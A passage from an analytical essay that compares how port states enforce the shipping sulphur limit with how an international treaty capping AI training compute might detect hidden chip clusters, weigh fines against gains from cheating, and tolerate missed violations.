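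Epoch had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a central guess of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold. The two results overlap, at about 530,000 and 700,000, which makes the general scale more believable, although the second estimate also relies on incomplete press reports.

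Comparing the number of chips a company imported with the number found at its sites can show that some are unaccounted for. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

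Trade statistics provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The two countries' records should match, just as a ship's copy of a fuel delivery note should match the supplier's. The gap means that servers probably moved unrecorded, but it doesn't show which buildings they are in now.

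These chips show that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents can leave the official record even while the United States is trying to stop the smuggling. None of them was necessarily part of a secret training cluster. Smugglers sold many of them in small lots, and owning them is legal in China.

### Electricity records

Electricity companies can see which customers use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, as data centres do. A 10 MW load is large enough to notice, but many other sites draw as much. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospital campuses also run continuously. At 1 MW, similar customers also include hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

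Power records work best alongside satellite images, since each can expose a site that the other misses. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but uses as much electricity as a smelter is worth inspecting. However, to get the records, the verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would be unlikely to allow.

A verifier would also need much finer data to recognise training. The power-meter method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested in simulation depends on a rhythm of about one cycle a second, which hourly readings would not show. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, not for finding sites.

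### Insiders, interviews and intelligence

A whistleblower who works on a project could reveal its cluster's location, size and purpose at once. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, discusses how to encourage whistleblowing. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in hostile countries, he suggests asylum that extends to their families.

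Small projects have fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95% with 300 such people but only 26% with 30. Colleagues chosen by a government for their loyalty would not act independently, but the example still shows why human sources are better at finding large clusters than small ones, as satellites are.

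A verifier can interview people without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for a verifier to interview many of them about their recent work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a similar right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Inconsistent answers could reveal a secret project even if the verifier did not know where it was. But a well-prepared person can lie, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

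National intelligence agencies can look for signs of hiring, chip rentals and payments. They can also intercept communications and recruit informants. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to use its own technical means of verification and forbade the other to interfere. Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that intelligence is hard for third parties to check. A government that accuses a rival may have to choose between persuading other countries and protecting its source.

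Confirming any of these leads would normally require an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so there is no record of whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in.

### The effect of a falling threshold

For now, the detection limit is low compared with the largest AI projects. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is less than 1% of the size of Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million. If training a dangerous model always required a site as large as Colossus 2, satellites would find almost any attempt.

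Better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster needed for a given capability. Suppose that a capability takes 10,000 H100s for a month, and that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. A month-long run would then take about 3,300 H100s after one year, 1,100 after two, 370 after three and 120 after four. After four years, inspectors would be looking for something the size of a shipping container instead of cooling towers.

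The number of places to check would grow as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every site in the first group. For the second group, they would also have to distinguish data centres from millions of ordinary buildings with similar electricity use. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million such buildings, it would produce 10,000 false leads.

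Tracking new chips from the factory would stop a hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier would then need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the treaty began. But if the search missed 1,000 chips because they were too few to matter at the time, those same chips could be enough to train a dangerous model a few years later.

The research restrictions in the draft treaty would slow this process, but small-scale research is even harder to detect than training. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the algorithmic improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The other half took more computing power, and many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers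 in hiding would progress more slowly.

### Whether several weak methods add up

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification can succeed only if verifiers can find hidden clusters, and they expect this part to fail first. If it does, verifiers will see only the computing that governments choose to show them, much as European port inspectors see few of the Russian-linked ships that pass Belgium.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because they expect their six layers of checks to be largely independent, so one would catch what another missed. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

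The two papers partly concern different sizes of cluster. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to the use of thousands of chips for several months, roughly what a run of 10^25 FLOP or more requires. They do not claim that their layers would find 100 chips in a container. Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism is therefore more justified for a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, while there is a reasonable case for optimism at 10^26 or 10^27.

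The chance of finding an undeclared cluster depends on how independent the layers of verification are. Three of the six layers use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and inspectors cannot attach a device to a chip they have not found. The search for hidden clusters therefore depends heavily on the other three: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and the chances were independent, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But a small, loyal and closely guarded team could evade all three together, and then the chance of missing the site would be nearer 50%.

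A blind trial would settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could mix data centres of known size with ordinary buildings and ask analysts who had not seen the list to find the data centres, first from satellite images alone and then with electricity records added. The trial would also have to count false alarms. Sites between 1 and 20 MW would be the most useful to test, because Clymer's sample has a gap there. With 60 sites in a size band, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

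The best available evidence on human sources is probably historical. Researchers could record how long secret weapons programmes that later became public stayed hidden, how many people knew about each, and whether the first warning came from an insider, an intelligence agency or an inspection. The results would support Baker and colleagues if several sources usually detected the same project independently, and the pessimists if most projects escaped every source until one lucky defection. This evidence would still be skewed, because it would leave out programmes that were never discovered.

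Once a treaty began, inspectors could compare manufacturers' serial numbers with the chips at declared sites, then check how many of the missing chips investigators had already known about. That would replace Epoch's assumed detection rate of 10% to 80% with a measured one, at least for the missing chips that were eventually found.

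## Jurisdiction, penalties and the gain from cheating

Detecting a violation achieves little unless a government with power over the violator acts on it. For ships, that government is usually the port state, whose fines are small compared with what an owner can save by burning illegal fuel. Most ships comply anyway, so something other than fines must explain much of the compliance.

### Why port states can enforce the limit

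On the open ocean, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state. Before the 2020 limit, the shipping trade publisher Riviera wrote that most flag states had neither the capacity nor the interest to check fuel at sea. Few coastguards would board a ship there to do so either. Flag states also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because owners pay fees to the registry and can choose where to register.

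Port states are in a stronger position because a cargo ship earns its money by delivering cargo, which regularly brings it within reach of some government's inspectors. Owners can't escape the limit by registering in a country that hasn't joined Annex VI, because the main IMO conventions forbid port inspectors to treat such ships more favourably than those of member countries. Ship Inspection's *What is the "no more favourable treatment" rule?* gives Annex VI as its example.

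By 2023, 105 countries had joined the annex, and their registers covered about 97% of the world's merchant tonnage. That percentage does not show how many ports carry out inspections.

The carriage ban extended this reach to voyages between countries outside the annex. If a ship later calls at Rotterdam after such a voyage with high-sulphur fuel in its tanks, Dutch inspectors no longer have to prove what it burned on the way. A ship that trades only between non-members still escapes enforcement, as do the Russian-linked tankers that pass Belgium without stopping.

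### The expected fine and the saving

Riviera put the price gap between compliant and non-compliant fuel at about $225 a tonne, so a ship that burned 1,000 tonnes of the cheaper fuel would save $225,000. A ship using 30 tonnes a day would burn that much in about a month. At that rate, a ship that cheated only during an eight-day visit to the North Sea would burn 240 tonnes and save $54,000.

Belgium is one of the few countries with published fines. Van Roy and colleagues list 32 police reports for sulphur violations from 2016 to 2022 and fines totalling €1,425,200. The fines cover only 2017 to 2021, because Belgium had no system of administrative fines for shipping offences in 2016 and the 2022 amounts were not yet available.

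| Year | Police reports | Total fines | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 | €112,400 | €16,100 |
| 2018 | 13 | €668,800 | €51,400 |
| 2019 | 4 | €452,000 | €113,000 |
| 2020 | 1 | €136,000 | €136,000 |
| 2021 | 2 (one dismissed) | €56,000 | €28,000 |

Excluding the dismissed case, the average fine was about €55,000. No owner appealed. One ship that inspectors boarded after a remote measurement in 2019 was fined €200,000.

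Under the EU's 2015 decision, a country in Belgium's position has to test fuel from about 4% of the ships that call each year, before any reductions. If a cheating ship faces a 4% chance of a test and an average fine of €55,000, its expected fine is €2,200. The table compares this with the saving of $225,000, or roughly €200,000.

| Illegal fuel burned | Saving | Expected fine | Fine needed to cancel the saving |
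|---|---|---|---|
| 240 tonnes | €48,000 | €2,200 | €1.2 million |
| 1,000 tonnes | €200,000 | €2,200 | €5 million |

Belgium's actual testing rate from 2016 to 2022 was only about 2.3%, which lowers the expected fine to about €1,200. Calling at more countries doesn't change the comparison much, because each visit adds another chance of being tested but also more fuel to save money on.

The calculation understates the risk for some ships. Belgian inspectors carried out enough document checks to cover about 32% of visiting ships a year, so an owner who bought high-sulphur fuel openly and kept an accurate delivery note would face a risk well above 4%. The risk is also higher for a ship that has triggered an aircraft alert. About 20 of every 100 Belgian alerts led to a confirmed violation, so the ship's expected fine would be about €11,000, which is still less than a quarter of the saving on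 240 tonnes.

Even if detection were certain, the average fine would only slightly exceed the €48,000 saved on a short visit. An owner who cheated on 1,000 tonnes of fuel would still profit.

The saving may be larger today. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists Rotterdam prices for 4 December 2026 of $668.50 a tonne for fuel that meets the 0.50% limit and $1,086.50 for marine gas oil, which ships commonly burn to meet the 0.10% limit. A ship that burned the cheaper fuel inside the control area would save $418 a tonne, or about $100,000 over eight days. Some ships use other 0.10% fuels that may cost less than gas oil, so this saving is probably near the top of the range.

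### What else could explain compliance

Being caught costs an owner more than the fine. Belgium's sulphur inspectors can't detain a ship, but ordinary port state inspectors can, and a detained ship earns nothing. Authorities can also make the crew pump off illegal fuel, which can cost more than the owner saved by buying it. Even if the fine, delay, removal and replacement fuel totalled $1 million, a 4% chance of a test would make the expected cost $40,000, less than a fifth of the saving on 1,000 tonnes.

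Contracts may matter more than inspections for some ships. A company that hires a ship for a period usually buys the fuel, so it would save money by using cheaper, non-compliant fuel, while the owner would have to deal with the inspector. Owners therefore have good reason to insist on a contract clause requiring compliant fuel. ICS refers owners to model clauses from the industry associations BIMCO and INTERTANKO.

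Insurers warn shipowners about the rules, but there appear to be no public figures on how often fear of losing cover has stopped anyone from cheating.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Riviera reports that the Trident Alliance, a group of 46 shipowners, campaigns for strict enforcement so that cheats can't undercut its members. Cargo customers showed little interest when some owners suggested continuously monitoring their ships' exhaust and reporting the results; they simply expected carriers to obey the law.

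Cheap fuel made cheating less attractive in 2020, because the gain depends on the price gap between the two fuels, which tends to narrow when oil prices fall. At a gap of $50 a tonne, a ship would save only about €11,000 on 240 tonnes. That is still five times the expected fine, so even at this gap the fine would not deter an owner who cared only about money and knew the odds.

No published study appears to separate these causes. Van Roy and colleagues measured how much aircraft alerts help inspectors find violators, but not how much the alerts deter owners. Three comparisons offer partial evidence.

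- Violations become more common 70 to 90 km from port, although fuel prices, contracts and insurance are the same there. This points to inspections, although differences in which ships were measured explain part of it.
- The 2022 rise in Danish violations, while helicopter flights continued, points to prices, although it is only one year.
- Violations by Russian-linked ships jumped after the 2022 invasion, but many of these ships lost access to European ports, insurers and customers at about the same time, and older ships joined the trade, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

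Researchers could compare monthly violation rates with the price gap in Rotterdam, separately for ships near port and far from it. They could also check whether owners who had paid a fine complied more often afterwards than similar owners who had not.

Consistent punishment may also have helped. Authorities around the North Sea recorded 996 sulphur violations from 2015 to 2022 and penalised 544 of them. After the global limit took effect, they recorded 111 violations and 102 penalties. Penalties often come a year after the violation, so some of those 102 were probably for earlier violations.

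### Finding a port for computing power

A developer can train a model, use it and profit from it without anything crossing a border. A foreign government that objects therefore has to look for something else the developer needs.

| Source of leverage | When it can stop a prohibited run | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Before the chips arrive | Anyone who already has enough chips or can make them |
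| Cloud access | Before or during training | Developers that own their chips |
| Market access | Only by deterrence, since it applies to the finished model | Anyone who uses the model privately |

Ships need to visit a port every few weeks, so port states regularly have leverage over them. But a computing cluster keeps working for years after its last delivery of chips. Cutting off chip supplies prevents the owner from expanding or replacing the cluster, but does little to stop a training run that the existing chips can finish in a month.

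*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to combine trade in chips with access to markets. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met minimum international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which should reduce the risk that international inspectors pass secrets to rivals. Countries without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

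The standards would require governments to license the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold (for example, 10^24 FLOP), companies that train large models, and data centres above a certain size (for example, 1,000 chips). Data centre operators would have to account for their chip purchases, report large training runs and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Regulators could turn this licensing system into a ban by refusing licences above a chosen threshold.

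Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains relied at any point on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries. Groups of countries already coordinate export controls on missile technology, nuclear materials and chemical weapons ingredients, with rules to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing seller.

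Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. If the restrictions were already in every certified country's law, governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. The condition would also make the system fragile, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

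The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below the standards of ICAO, the UN aviation agency. IMO also audits governments but cannot punish them, and leaves port states to delay, detain or turn away ships. Trager and colleagues quote an IMO description of the economic consequences for a non-compliant state as "serious and far reaching", but it comes from guidance on maritime security, so it is weak evidence about pollution rules. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims.

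Import restrictions would be harder to enforce for AI than for ships. An inspector can test a ship's fuel, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a machine part whether an engineer designed it with a model from an uncertified country. Certifying whole countries helps with goods that come directly from an uncertified country, but not with goods from elsewhere if someone used that country's model at an earlier stage of production. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to develop further.

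The proposal also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. MARPOL likewise exempts warships, which are a small part of world shipping. But a secret government project might be the training run that a compute treaty most needed to prevent.

Later work seems to have developed the export half of the idea further than the import half. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* summarised the proposal in 2024 but did not test it. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would let governments halt chip production if tracking failed, which is a more drastic form of supply leverage. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips went. Neither would give governments leverage over a country that already had enough chips.

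### The Net-Zero Framework

Since 2025 the IMO has had trouble agreeing on new climate rules, which shows how much a system of this kind depends on large markets. In April 2025 its members approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to Annex VI that would have required ships to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel in steps or pay for the excess. Under the draft, ships that missed the looser of two targets would have paid $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

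The United States walked out of the April talks and later threatened countries that supported the framework. The measures Washington considered included sanctions, port fees, and restrictions on visas and port access, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). S&P Global reported that they could include blocking ships from American ports and gas terminals. Members met in October 2025 to adopt the framework but voted to postpone the decision for a year, by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Ship Technology.

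They still could not agree a year later, when the committee's latest meeting ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia again led the opposition, joined by some large flag states. The Maritime Executive also cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting countries.

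The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that it would begin with one set of targets instead of two and leave the figures for later negotiation. Companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Members might also reconsider how to enforce the framework, according to Ship & Bunker, whose *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that some delegations dispute whether Annex VI can require payments.

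IMO members plan to negotiate a new text on shipping emissions in April 2027 and could adopt it later that year. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to agree on the guidelines, verification and certification the rules would need.

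The opponents were a minority. Carbon Brief lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the framework's supporters, and World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries backed the framework's core design. More countries may want a vote on the framework. Qatar joined Annex VI in September 2026, which will bind it to the existing rules and give it a vote, according to ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026).

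IMO's members can still agree on air pollution. At their spring 2026 meeting they adopted an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, which its supporters call the world's largest (The Maritime Executive, 2026). The same committee, working under the same annex, extended the stricter sulphur rules in the year it failed to agree on carbon. It failed because a few powerful countries objected to the cost of the carbon rules and to the idea of a global charge, not because the inspection system had become less effective.

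A ban on large training runs would probably divide governments more like the carbon rules did than like the sulphur limit has, because it would ask the countries with the most computing power to give up something they regard as valuable. Both supporters and opponents of a rule can use port access to apply pressure. European governments use it to enforce the sulphur limit, and the United States threatened to use it against countries that supported the carbon rules. The United States could make the same threat with chips and cloud services, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

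### Penalties for AI developers

The AI laws in force or about to take effect in 2026 set very different maximum fines. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. Both laws penalise failures to meet safety and reporting duties.

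The chip-time formula gives a rough cost for the runs these laws cover. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The computing costs below assume a rental price of $2 per H100-hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Computing cost | $1 million fine as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 7% |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 0.7% |
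| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 0.07% |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so the full cost of a model is higher. New York's law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, where its maximum fine for a first violation is less than 1% of the computing cost. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, several times the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

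For deterrence, however, the fine has to be compared with the profit from breaking the rule, not with the cost of the run. If p is the chance of being caught, F the fine and G the profit, a developer that cares only about money and keeps the model either way will obey only if

p × F > G

Suppose a prohibited model would bring in $500 million more than it cost. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed that amount only for a company with a turnover above roughly $33 billion.

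Taking the model off the market would work better than a fine because it would remove the gain from cheating, as removing illegal fuel from a ship does. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is one of the existing powers over AI closest to a port state's power to detain a ship, but it covers only the EU market. It would not affect a company that used the model for its own research, and neither a recall nor a fine would deter a government running a secret project.

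### How many violations a verifier can miss

One ship's violation does little damage. Burning 1,000 tonnes of fuel with 3.50% sulphur instead of 0.50% releases about 60 extra tonnes of sulphur dioxide, less than a thousandth of 1% of the yearly reduction IMO expected from the limit. If 5% of the world's ship fuel broke the limit in this way, the rule would still deliver about 95% of its benefit. Governments can therefore tolerate some cheating, catch some violators later and fine them.

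Supporters of a prohibition on large training runs fear that a single successful violation could cause most or all of the harm the prohibition is meant to prevent. A finished model is a set of files that fits on a few portable drives. Once someone has copied it, fining the developer or closing the data centre doesn't remove the copies.

If a verifier misses each prohibited run with probability m, and there are k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

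Q = 1 − (1 − m)^k

| Chance of missing one run | Q for 1 attempt | Q for 3 attempts | Q for 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

Missing 5% of violations would be excellent for ship fuel, but over ten attempts to train a catastrophic model it would leave a 40% chance of disaster. That figure assumes the attempts are independent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a method of concealment that worked once might work again.

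A verifier also has to count late detection as a miss. Belgium typically confirmed violations two days after the alert, soon enough to impose a fine. Shavit's inspection scheme is designed to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within about a month of its end, but by then the developer could already have copied the model. To prevent harm, verifiers would need to detect a run while it was still under way, which favours continuous monitoring over periodic inspections.

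Better detection would also reduce the number of attempts to cheat. If verifiers always stopped the runs they detected, a government would try only if its chance of success times the gain exceeded its chance of being caught times the loss. If the loss were ten times the gain, a detection rate above about 9% would deter it. But if a government expected the model to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, even the largest realistic trade penalty might not deter it.

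Not every breach would be catastrophic, however. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the training compute that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, and its release did not cause a catastrophe. A treaty can set its ceiling well below the level its parties consider dangerous, so that they can tolerate verifiers missing some small violations as long as verifiers almost never miss a large one. Large runs are also easier to detect. But at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress would erase a hundredfold margin in about four years.
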